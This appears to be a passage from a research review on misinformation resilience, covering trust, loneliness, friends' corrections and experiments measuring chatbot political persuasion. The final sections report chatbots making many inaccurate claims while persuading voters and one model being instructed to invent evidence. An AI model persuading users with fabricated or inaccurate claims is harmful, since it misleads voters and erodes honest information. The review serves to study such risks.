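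Boulianne, Tenove and Buffie (2022), in *Complicating the Resilience Model*, examined whether such mixed results came from how researchers measured resilience. In February 2021 they surveyed 6,068 people in the US, the UK, France and Canada and used three measures. They asked whether people had heard of five COVID-19 stories that fact-checkers had identified as false, such as the claim that the vaccine sterilizes women. They also asked how often people had seen misinformation on social media in the past month, and whether they had ever shared any, even by accident.

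Trust in national news media did not have the protective role it has in the framework. People with more confidence in the news had heard of more of the false stories in all four countries. In the UK alone, they reported seeing less misinformation about COVID-19. In every country except Canada, they were more likely to say they had shared misinformation. Across the whole sample, each step up a five-step confidence scale multiplied the odds of having shared it by 1.18, which would raise the average chance of 17% to about 19%.

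The more often Canadians used the CBC, their public broadcaster, the more false stories they had heard of, and frequent users of both the CBC and the BBC reported seeing more misinformation. Boulianne and colleagues suggest that the CBC may report on false claims that circulate on social media. If so, its audience would hear about them while learning that they are false.

The same explanation may also account for some of the results on sharing. People can report sharing misinformation only if they later discover that it was false, and those who trust the news have more chances to find out. None of the three measures recorded whether people believed anything, so the study gives more reason to doubt the measures than to doubt the value of trust. It also shows how easily the measures can mislead. Americans reported the least exposure to misinformation about COVID-19, at 46% compared with 59%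 in the UK, but many said the misinformation they had seen was about the presidential election. Yet 22% of Americans said they had shared misinformation on some topic, compared with 12% of Britons.

The results for social media were more consistent. People who followed news organizations on social media had heard of more false stories in all four countries and reported more exposure to misinformation. Outside the UK, they were also clearly more likely to have shared it. Boulianne and colleagues think social media use matters more to a society's resilience than any other condition in the framework.

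Much of what these studies measure is people's willingness to share false posts, which has little to do with a private chat. Researchers have good reason to measure it, because false posts do their damage by spreading. But a chatbot can make a false claim to a million people without any of them passing it on, and someone too careful to share a dubious post might still come to believe what it says during a long conversation.

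### Trust in scientists, journalists and politicians

Surveys that ask what people believe are more relevant to the question. Roozenbeek, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, asked people in the UK, Ireland, Spain, the US and Mexico to rate the reliability of six false or misleading statements from 1 to 7. One was that 5G networks make people more susceptible to the virus. Most people were unconvinced, and the average rating was 2.46. The most widely believed statement was that a laboratory in Wuhan had engineered the virus, which 37% of the Spanish sample rated above the midpoint.

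The researchers then estimated how ratings varied with each kind of trust, holding constant the other kinds, age, education, political views and several other characteristics. Each number below is roughly the difference in points on the seven-point scale when trust is one standard deviation higher.

| | Scientists | Journalists | Politicians' handling of COVID-19 | WHO's handling of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
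| All countries | −0.24* | 0.11* | 0.14* | −0.08* |
| Ireland | −0.28* | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mexico | −0.16* | 0.11* | 0.30* | −0.28* |
| Spain | −0.22* | 0.12* | 0.15* | 0.06 |
| UK | −0.29* | 0.12* | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| US | −0.30* | 0.02 | 0.35* | −0.04 |

People who trusted scientists more found the false statements less reliable in every country. *Misinformation about COVID-19* (Agley and Xiao, 2021) also found a strong association with trust in science among 660 people in the US. But the association depended on whom people trusted. In Mexico, people who had more trust in the World Health Organization's approach believed the false statements less, while those who had more trust in politicians' approach believed them more, by almost the same amount. A plausible reason is that some politicians were contradicting health agencies, although the survey did not record what politicians said.

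The results for journalists compare people who have the same trust in scientists but different trust in journalists, so someone who trusts both could still believe fewer falsehoods than someone who trusts neither. Being better with numbers was associated with a larger drop in ratings than trust was, at 0.40 points across all countries, while getting information about the virus from social media was associated with a rise of 0.35 points.

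Roozenbeek and colleagues took the false statements from the WHO's own list of myths. Someone who defers to health authorities will reject whatever is on that list, so trust in scientists and low scores on the scale partly measure the same deference. This matters little if the authorities are right, as they clearly were about 5G, but it means the study could not detect people who believed something false because a scientist had said it.

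Researchers also cannot tell good judgement from general suspicion when most of the statements they ask about are false. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of demographic and psychological factors, uses signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones separately from how readily they accept any claim. Suppose Ana accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while Ben accepts 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Ben believes fewer falsehoods, but Ana is much better at telling true claims from false ones. Roozenbeek and colleagues did include two true statements and an ambiguous one, but answers to the three were not consistent enough to form a scale.

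Studies differ in what they count as believing a false claim. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a systematic review, describes surveys in Singapore that grouped "do not know" answers with wrong ones. The review also concludes that the role of trust in how people judge claims varied with the claim and the setting.

### Whether distrust comes first

Believing false claims could lower people's trust in scientists, so these numbers don't show that trust protects people from such claims. A man who becomes convinced that vaccines contain microchips has to explain why scientists deny it, and the easiest explanation is that they are lying. He has to choose, as Sperber and colleagues described, between doubting a belief and doubting the speaker who contradicts it. A survey taken afterwards would find low trust together with high belief in misinformation, even though the belief had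 caused the fall in trust.

Roozenbeek and colleagues say that they cannot infer causes from their data. For example, people who found misinformation more reliable were less willing to get vaccinated. Misinformation might have made them less willing, but wariness of vaccines might also make people more receptive to false claims about them. If both are true, each would make the other worse.

Where trust does come first, it helps only if the trusted body is reliable. If a health agency made 100 claims and 95 were true, a person who accepted 90% of them would end up with about 86 true beliefs and 4 or 5 false ones. If only 40 were true, the same person would end up with 36 true beliefs and 54 false ones. A less trusting person who accepted 30% of the claims would have fewer false beliefs in both cases, but would also miss most of the truth when the agency was reliable.

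*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extends the framework of Humprecht and colleagues to the Visegrád group (Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia). It finds that the link between trust in the media and resilience depends on media capture, the degree to which governments or their allies control news outlets. Russia seems to be a more extreme case. People who believe conspiracy theories usually trust institutions less, but Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025) note in *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?* that this relationship reverses in Russia, where the state spreads many of the theories.

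The weighted-average model treated an agency's position as a fixed point that could stop a group's views from drifting. The surveys suggest that people do anchor their views in this way, but as willingly to a politician as to a health agency. Someone who trusts a government that spreads false stories might even end up with more accurate views after talking to a chatbot that contradicts it. To test whether trust changes what happens during such a conversation, experiments would need to measure trust beforehand.

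### Loneliness and conspiracy beliefs

Friends and family should matter too if conversation with them corrects mistakes. The best long-term survey on the subject measured loneliness instead of counting social ties. Loneliness is the painful sense of having fewer or worse relationships than one wants, so a person can be lonely with a large family or content with two friends. Loneliness is therefore a rough guide to social embeddedness at best.

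*Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* (Bierwiaczonek, Fluit and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 2,215 Norwegians who first took part at school in 1992, at an average age of 15. Participants reported how lonely they felt at five points up to 2020, when they also answered questions about their general tendency to see conspiracies behind events.

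People who were lonelier as teenagers were more inclined towards conspiracy theories in their forties. Each additional standard deviation of loneliness at the start was associated with 0.11 standard deviations more conspiracist thinking at the end. People whose loneliness rose faster over the years also scored higher, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation in the rate of change. Adjusting for symptoms of depression and anxiety left the first figure unchanged and reduced the second to 0.11. These differences are small, so loneliness is only a weak predictor of who believes in conspiracy theories.

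One explanation Bierwiaczonek and colleagues offer is that lonely people lack the social feedback that might correct their views as they form, which is close to what Festinger's theory would predict. They also suggest that a conspiracy theory can protect lonely people's self-image by blaming malicious others for their isolation, or give them a community of fellow believers. An accurate chatbot could supply some of the missing correction if that is mainly what lonely people lack, but if they mainly want company, a friendly chatbot might win their trust whatever it told them. The survey could not distinguish between these possibilities because it included no question on whom people talked to about their beliefs.

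The study also could not establish that loneliness came before belief in conspiracies, because nobody asked the participants about conspiracies in 1992. Some of the lonely teenagers may already have had suspicious views that put their classmates off.

Bertlich and colleagues tested whether loneliness predicts later belief in conspiracies and whether such belief predicts later loneliness. They surveyed a German panel, which started with 1,604 people, three times between December 2020 and July 2021, and an Austrian panel of about 1,500 people five times between May 2020 and March 2022. Their statistical method separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person. This let them check whether people who were lonelier than usual in one round believed in conspiracies more than usual in a later round, and vice versa.

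People who were lonelier on average believed in conspiracies more, with correlations of 0.22 in Germany and 0.25 in Austria. But in both countries, a rise in someone's loneliness was not a statistically significant predictor of a later rise in their conspiracy beliefs, or vice versa.

Some third characteristic may explain why loneliness and conspiracy beliefs go together. Bertlich and colleagues mention mild paranoia and low socio-economic status, which are associated with both. They could also have missed a causal effect. People in the German panel with strong conspiracist views were more likely to drop out, and the Austrian survey measured loneliness with a single question. The panels were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones. A few months of unusual loneliness during a pandemic may also have much less effect than decades of it, so the Norwegian results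 could still reflect a slow effect.

Other evidence suggests that conspiracy beliefs damage relationships. Bertlich and colleagues cite studies in which friends and relatives of QAnon believers said their relationship had worsened since the person began to believe. In experiments, participants were less satisfied with a relationship after imagining that the other person believed in conspiracy theories. Believers may therefore lose the people best placed to argue with them. In an interview study, fifteen former believers described feeling more isolated when they first got involved and again when they left.

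That final stage of isolation seems important for persuasion by chatbots. People who change their minds can lose the friends who shared their old belief, even when their new view is more accurate. Surveys would record such a person as sociable while they held the false belief and lonely soon after they gave it up.

### Who asks chatbots about politics

The surveys of loneliness and of trust in scientists described above all took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots, and about 42% of those users searched for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. These figures imply that about one adult in five used a chatbot to look things up.

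Far fewer people may ask about politics, because Mia Taylor's request for help with her ballot and a question about bus times would both count as searches for information. The two percentages also don't show whether people who ask chatbots about politics trust institutions less than others do.

People who use chatbots for political information could be more distrustful of the news than others, or more engaged with it. Humprecht and colleagues thought that people who distrust the news look for alternatives. A chatbot is an obvious one. But people who are very interested in politics probably have more political questions to ask. Boulianne and colleagues found that such people had heard of more false stories about COVID-19 than others, which suggests that they follow the news closely. Zaller would expect them to recognize slanted arguments more often too. Someone who trusts newspapers may also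 use a chatbot to find out what the papers have reported.

If distrustful people are more likely to consult chatbots, chatbots could shift their views more on average, even if trust made no difference once a conversation had begun. Suppose that 20% of distrustful people and 10% of trusting people ask a chatbot about an election, and that it moves the views of everyone who asks by 5 points. The average view then shifts by 1 point among the distrustful and by 0.5 points among the trusting. An experiment that assigned everyone a conversation would not show this difference, because both groups would shift by 5 points.

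To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they trust particular institutions and what they ask chatbots about. A single survey would not be enough, because getting news from a chatbot for a year could change how much someone trusts newspapers. Researchers would need to survey people before they started getting news from chatbots and then several times afterward, as Bertlich and colleagues did with loneliness.

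## Experiments on friends, discussion and correction without AI

Experiments can test more directly than surveys whether other people weaken the effect of a persuasive message, because researchers decide who sees the message and sometimes what a participant's companions think or have read. The studies below used newspaper articles, television clips and rumours rather than persuasive chatbots, and the people who might have protected participants were friends, fellow group members and strangers online.

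### Like-minded and mixed company

In 2004 the psychologists Penny Visser and Robert Mirabile published four studies of whether the opinions of the people around someone make that person harder to persuade. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) describe the studies in a review of research on attitude strength. In two of them, participants talked in groups by computer about campus issues, such as whether a university should search dormitories unannounced. The researchers made the other members appear either to share the participant's view or to be divided. The participant then received a message arguing against her view. Participants in divided groups changed their minds more than those in like-minded groups.

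Perhaps participants had simply taken the group's opinions as a sign of what students in general thought. To check, Visser and Mirabile told some participants that the opinions came from people in a previous study. The mix of opinions then made no difference. It mattered only when the opinions came from people the participants were dealing with, much as Festinger would have expected. But the participants had only just met these people, through a computer. If the opinions of such new acquaintances can carry this much weight, those of a companion chatbot that someone talks to every day might carry some weight too.

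The other two studies found the same pattern in people's real networks, one of them in a nationally representative sample. Unlike in the laboratory, people with firm opinions may have chosen friends who agree with them, or may wrongly assume that their friends do. Lindsey Levitan and Visser therefore followed two intakes of first-year students whose university had assigned them to dormitories at random. The students were wrong about which side a friend was on only about 10% of the time, and those with firm views were no more likely to be wrong. On one of the two issues, students did tend to keep friends who agreed with them, but those with the firmest views were no more likely to do so. Eaton and colleagues conclude that the company people keep affects how easily they change their minds. The evidence is good, but the university randomly assigned only rooms, and students could still choose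 their friends from among their neighbours.

Doubt seems to explain part of the link between mixed networks and persuasion. People in mixed networks felt more torn about the issue and less certain of their own view, and the link shrank when Visser and Mirabile controlled for these feelings.

Another possibility is that people with mixed networks think harder about what they read. Levitan and Visser (2008), in *The impact of the social context on resistance to persuasion*, tested this on a national sample of US adults. Participants rated how similar each network member's political views were to their own, then received either strong or weak arguments against their position. As before, people in mixed networks changed their views more. Strong arguments also moved them further than weak ones, whereas people in like-minded networks reacted about equally to both, which suggests that they paid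 little attention to the quality of the arguments.

Like-minded friends therefore seem to make people harder to persuade more than they protect them from bad arguments. Friends with mixed views seem to improve people's judgement, but also make them easier to persuade. The improvement in judgement may be smaller with a chatbot, because "strong" arguments in these experiments were compelling ones, and a fabricated statistic can make an argument compelling. A reader who weighs arguments carefully but can't check the figures may be more persuaded by the fabrication than a less careful reader.

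Having a social network with mixed views may also make a changed opinion matter less to the person who holds it. In a study of opinions on legal abortion, Levitan, Visser and a colleague found that people with more divided networks were less willing to do things like wear a badge stating their position, because the issue mattered less to them. It could therefore be easy for a chatbot to change such people's opinions but hard for it to get them to act.

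*Do disagreeable political discussion networks undermine attitude strength?* (Robison et al., 2018) tested whether disagreement weakens attitudes in a new national dataset and found no such weakening. Robison et al. knew of only one earlier nationally representative study that focused on how real discussion networks relate to the strength of political attitudes, by Visser and Mirabile. The conflict between the two may be partly about definitions, because how strongly someone holds an opinion is not quite the same as how far a message moves it. Eaton and colleagues argue that "attitude strength" combines properties that behave differently. In one study they describe, people who knew more about a policy became more moderate when they read conflicting evidence, while people who considered it more important moved less. The laboratory result is the firmest so far, and how much it matters among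 real friends is less certain.

If the effect is real, it persists in a private chat, because the user brings her certainty or doubts with her even if no friend is present or knows about the conversation. An ordinary survey experiment could detect this form of protection if researchers asked participants beforehand whether the people close to them share the opinion in question.

### Discussion after a slanted article

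Other experiments looked at what happens after people receive a message. In *Framing and Deliberation*, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003) had people read a newspaper-style article about a proposal to reform campaign finance. One version emphasised free speech, which limits on spending might restrict, and the other emphasised special interests, whose influence the limits might reduce. Emphasising one consideration like this is called framing, and the framing effect is the difference in support for the reform between the two groups of readers.

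Some participants gave their opinion without discussing the article, and others discussed it in a small group first. In some groups everyone had read the same version, and in others some members had read the version about free speech and the rest had read the one about special interests.

Readers who had no discussion showed a framing effect, as in many earlier studies. The effect persisted in groups whose members had all read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both versions. Discussion therefore protected people only when someone in the group had read something that their own article left out.

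These groups were mixed in a different sense from Visser and Mirabile's. Druckman and Nelson varied what members had read, not what they already thought, so two people with identical politics would count as mixed if they had read different articles. Together, the studies also suggest that friends who disagree can leave someone unsure, and so easier to persuade, before a message arrives, but can supply what it omitted afterwards. A woman with friends on both sides of an issue might shift her view more than others during a chat with a chatbot, then shift back further after talking to her friends at dinner. A researcher who questioned her straight after the chat would record only the first shift.

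The disappearance of a framing effect also doesn't show that people arrived at the better view, and on campaign finance there may be no agreed way to tell which view is better. Suppose that support for the reform averages 5 on a seven-point scale among readers of the special-interests article and 3 among readers of the free-speech article. If both groups settle at 4 after talking, the framing effect is zero. It would also be zero if both settled at 5 because the special-interests readers were more persuasive. The experiment shows only that people's opinions stopped depending on which article they happened to read.

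When Druckman and Nelson recontacted participants about ten days later, the framing effect had faded even without discussion. Discussion with the right people had only removed it sooner. That still matters to a voter who reads something the night before an election, but if effects fade this quickly on their own, friends have little left to correct two weeks later. However, a single article is a modest treatment, and a long conversation with an AI may have a more lasting effect.

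### When talk spreads the effect

Discussion can also spread a message to people who never received it directly. Partisan news channels in the United States, for example, could have more influence than their small audiences suggest, because viewers talk to their friends. James Druckman, Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain (2018) tested this in *No Need to Watch*. They showed partisan programming to some participants and not to others, then brought viewers and non-viewers together to discuss the issue. Afterward, the non-viewers had also moved in the direction of the coverage. How this worked depended on whether the group contained supporters of one party or both.

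This is another case of two-step flow, with opinion leaders passing along a slant. It supports Gitlin against Katz, at least for groups whose members share a party and have no competing source. The two experiments by Druckman and his colleagues are fairly easy to reconcile, because in both, people learned from whoever in the room knew something they did not. Opposing slants cancelled out when members brought both to the group, but when only one slant entered, everyone absorbed some of it.

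Spread of this kind could matter a great deal for estimates of a chatbot's total influence. Suppose a chatbot moves 5% of a population by 10 points each, which raises the average by 0.5 points. If each user then talks to two people who have not used the chatbot, and each of them moves by 5 points, the indirect effect is

0.05 × 2 × 5 = 0.5 points,

so the total doubles to 1 point. An experiment that compares users with non-users would miss the second half of this, and could even understate the first half if some of the comparison group were friends of users. On these figures, having many friends helps a chatbot's message to travel. A lonely person may be easier to persuade, but he has nobody to pass the argument on to.

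### Corrections from friends and from strangers

Correction is simpler than exchanging considerations in a discussion group, because one person just tells another that a claim is false. Encrypted messaging apps are a useful place to study correction because, as in a private chat, outsiders such as fact-checkers cannot see what people send each other. A correction therefore usually has to come from someone in the conversation.

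Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022), in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, found that people passed on corrections more readily when they came from someone close or someone who shared their politics. The team's earlier report, *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), describes such an experiment with smartphone users in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give the first name of a real contact who was either close (a friend or relative) or a casual acquaintance, and who either agreed or disagreed with them about politics. Participants saw a false story that suited their own party, followed by a correction that they imagined the named contact had sent.

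People said they were more likely to share the correction if they were close to the contact or agreed with the contact about politics, and most likely if both were true. The closeness result needs some care because it rests mainly on how close participants said they were to the contact. A comparison of the randomly assigned groups confirmed it only among participants who passed the attention checks, about half of each sample. Closeness made no difference when people did not believe the correction.

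Pasquetto and colleagues' findings on belief are about the format of the correction. Voice messages reduced belief in the false story more than text or images did, clearly in India and less clearly in Pakistan. So a friend's name helped a correction to spread, but the experiment gives much less evidence that it made the correction more convincing.

People's reluctance to correct each other seems to be a bigger obstacle. In interviews with 60 people in India and Nigeria, most found correcting others awkward and would do it only with close friends. Some thought it was not their place, and some Nigerians said their culture discouraged correcting elders or people of higher status. Only four of the 60 routinely corrected others on WhatsApp: two journalists, a librarian and a retired professor.

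When somebody does speak up, even a casual reply may help, such as a cousin typing "I don't think that's true" without giving a reason. In an online experiment with about 5,100 people in India, Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024, *“I Don't Think That's True, Bro!”*) found that corrections from other users substantially reduced belief in misinformation. BOOM's *How to be a fact checking warrior on WhatsApp*, which describes an earlier version of the study, notes that unsophisticated corrections in a WhatsApp thread also worked.

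Badrinathan was also part of a team that got much weaker results. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw the posts alone. A second group saw, under four of the false posts, a short comment from another user saying the claim was wrong. A third group saw the comment with a link to a news organisation's fact-check and a preview showing its headline and source. Everyone rated the claims from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate) and, on a similar scale, how likely they were to share each post.

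| | Belief, comment only | Belief, comment and link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment and link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16* | −0.07 | −0.17* |

Each number is the change in points compared with the uncorrected posts, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes. The largest effect on belief was in India, where it fell by about 11%.

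Low initial belief explains some of this. The reported percentages imply that British participants who saw no correction rated the false claims at about 0.9 on average, below "not very accurate", so corrections could lower belief only a little. In India and Brazil the average was nearer 1.5, and the effects were still small. The setting may also matter, since a comment under a public post is easier to ignore than a reply in a group chat. Both teams studied replies from strangers, so their results don't show how a friend's correction would compare.

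Corrections worked about equally well for people who trusted the news and people who didn't, and for people more and less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. But correcting some false posts had no detectable effect on belief in the uncorrected ones. A chatbot may make a dozen claims in ten minutes, and a friend who hears about one and refutes it probably won't change the person's belief in the other eleven.

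The evidence is mixed on whether corrections work better when they come from friends than from strangers. Altay and colleagues cite earlier work in which a correction from the World Health Organization and one from an anonymous Facebook user had similar effects, which suggests that the content matters more than the source. The best evidence that friends have an advantage comes from Twitter. For *Political Fact-Checking on Twitter* (2018), Drew Margolin, Aniko Hannak and Ingmar Weber collected cases from 2012 to 2014 in which one user had answered another's false claim with a fact-check. Users were more likely to accept the correction when they and the corrector followed each other than when the corrector was a stranger. The researchers found the same pattern in a second set of cases from 2015 and 2016.

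These data are observational, with no random assignment of correctors, and people may word corrections more politely to friends or choose friends who are likely to take them well. People also accepted corrections in public, where they could concede a point to keep the peace with someone they would meet again, yet go on believing the rumour. Friends may be somewhat more effective than strangers at correcting people, but their larger advantage is probably that they are more often present to do so.

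### Pooling estimates

Correction depends on somebody in the group knowing the answer. Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola (2019) studied groups in which perhaps nobody did. In the two online experiments of *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, people in single-party networks estimated politically charged numbers of the kind that Democrats and Republicans tend to get wrong in different directions. Participants saw the estimates of the people they were connected to and could then revise their own.

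The groups' estimates became more accurate after the exchange, and the gap between the parties narrowed, even though no one had heard from the other party. Much of the writing on echo chambers would predict that such groups get worse.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let the correct answer be 100, and let four people guess 90, 80, 40 and 30, for an average of 60. Each then sees that average. If all four move halfway towards it, their new guesses are 75, 70, 50 and 45, and the average is still 60. Exchange has brought them closer together without making the group more accurate. But people who are nearly right tend to revise less, perhaps because they know more. If the two best guessers move only a tenth of the way, to 87 and 78, while the others move halfway, to 50 and 45, the average becomes

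(87 + 78 + 50 + 45) / 4 = 65.

The group's guesses improved although nobody was told the answer. This was possible because members made their first guesses separately and the better-informed ones stuck to theirs. Both happened even though the members belonged to the same political party.

If the four people heard from a chatbot instead of each other, and it told them all 40, moving halfway towards that answer would change their guesses to 65, 60, 40 and 35, and the average would fall to 50. If the chatbot said 100, the average would rise to 80. When everybody listens to the same source, the group's accuracy depends on that source. Becker, Devon Brackbill and Centola (2017) found something similar in an earlier experiment with people. Networks in which everyone had equal influence became more accurate, but networks with one central member moved towards that member's estimate, which could make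 them more or less accurate.

Estimates are an easy case because one person can report a number to another without losing any information. When people argue about immigration, they tell stories, express loyalties and cite selected facts, and the least informed person may do most of the talking.

### What has to happen before friends can help

Except for the certainty that people get from like-minded friends, all of the protection in these experiments depended on three conditions: people exchanged views, at least one of them had information or an opinion that the message had not supplied, and the disputed claim was in front of them. The researchers mostly arranged these conditions themselves, but nobody arranges them after a private chat with a chatbot.

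Chatting with an AI may give a user less reason to talk to friends. Someone puzzled by a ballot measure might once have asked a colleague, but if a chatbot has already answered her question and her objections, she may regard the matter as settled. The chat can also give her something to bring up at lunch. Druckman and Nelson's participants talked because the experiment required it, so their results don't show which effect is more common.

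Whether her friends would know anything different depends on what they have been reading and which chatbots they use. Friends who all get the same slant from one assistant are like the groups whose members all read the same version of the article. Tailoring could sometimes prevent this. If a chatbot stresses cost to one friend and fairness to another, they have in effect read different versions, and they might find this out if they compared what it told them. Tailoring is less likely to help when the chatbot tells each user what she already believes, because friends usually believe similar things.

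Friends also seldom see the chatbot's original claim. They normally hear the user's retelling, which may leave out a wrong statistic but keep the conclusion that depended on it. They may not even learn that a chatbot was involved. If the user shows them the screen, they can read the whole argument, which gives them more to examine than most conversations do.

Rough numbers suggest how quickly these requirements add up. Suppose that 30% of users mention the subject to a friend within a week, that half of those friends have something different to contribute, and that 40% of the users in question repeat the chatbot's claim well enough for the friend to respond to it. Friends then get a real opportunity in

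0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06,

or 6% of cases. If the chatbot moved everyone by 10 points and friends undid the whole change whenever they had the opportunity, the average effect would fall only from 10 points to 9.4. Those figures are guesses, and close friends who talk about politics every day would do much better. But even a perfect corrector makes little difference on average if she rarely hears the claim, and raising any one of the three shares would help more than making her more persuasive.

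## Experiments on how strongly chatbots persuade

The 10-point shift in that last calculation is close to what researchers have found in the largest experiments on chatbots. Most of these are survey experiments on political issues in which participants give their opinions again as soon as the conversation ends, before they have talked to anyone else or had time to forget.

### Early comparisons with people

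Until about the middle of 2025, chatbots seemed no more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 SD in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. They are also a poor guide to today's chatbots, because five of the 12 comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven of the 12 participants read a single message and could not reply.

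One of the seven studies, the 2025 experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, found Claude about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le, who all worked on that experiment, later repeated the comparison with newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports their two experiments, which had 19,145 participants in total. In the first, a campaign video lasting 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported in-state tuition for these immigrants by about 14 percentage points, while four chatbots raised it by about 20 on average. Chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by about 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for a video. The second comparison is weaker because the minimum wage video failed to load and the researchers had to estimate its effect from their earlier study.

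Some of the chatbots' lead over the video may be due to the extra time people spent with them. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which takes longer to read than the video takes to watch. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the chatbots' arguments were better, though a campaign might not care why the chatbots did better.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues found effects of 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 for GPT-5, 15 for Gemini 3 and 12 for Grok 4. All four models are now at least a year old, and their successors may rank differently.

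Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that randomly assigned people to talk with a model that backed one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the US experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). That is less than half the typical shift in experiments on policies, perhaps because most Americans already knew a lot about both candidates.

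Lin and colleagues found larger effects than video advertisements usually have, but they took the figures for advertisements from earlier studies with different participants. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so such a warning evidently doesn't fully protect people. The chatbots sometimes got facts wrong, especially when they supported right-wing positions, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

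### Why some chatbots persuade more than others

The largest experiments, by Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much information the models had about the participant. The table shows how much each change added to the models' persuasive effect, measured in points of agreement on a 0 to 100 scale.

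| Change to the chatbot | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
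| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two releases of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Many small models of this kind run on a laptop, so a campaign would not need the cooperation of a large AI company.

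Tailoring messages to the participant added at most 1 point of persuasion, less than many people had feared. In some conditions the model received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in others the researchers also trained models on details such as age, gender and party. Even without such data, a chatbot responds to whatever the user types. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message by the same model. Part of the difference may come from answering objections and part from length, since several replies usually add up to more than 200 words.

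Much of the variation seems to come from how much information a chatbot provides. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and called this number information density. Across the eight sets of instructions they compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to use facts worked better than telling it to use stories. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to use deep canvassing (non-judgmental listening combined with personal stories), worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

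When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. Telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

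The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The average effect would be 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. Such a chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%), in the average condition.

Information may matter less for some newer models. Chen and colleagues gave chatbots the same instruction to use facts and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. The instruction may add little because newer models already offer plenty of facts, but that would not explain why it made GPT-5 less persuasive. Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies,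 and the use of explicit sources and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change. Conversations in which the chatbot urged the user to act, for example by calling a state representative, were associated with the largest changes. Chatbots may make such suggestions mainly to users who already sound convinced, so this doesn't show that the suggestions were persuasive.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

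Most early comparisons tested AI against ordinary people or short campaign messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

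| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
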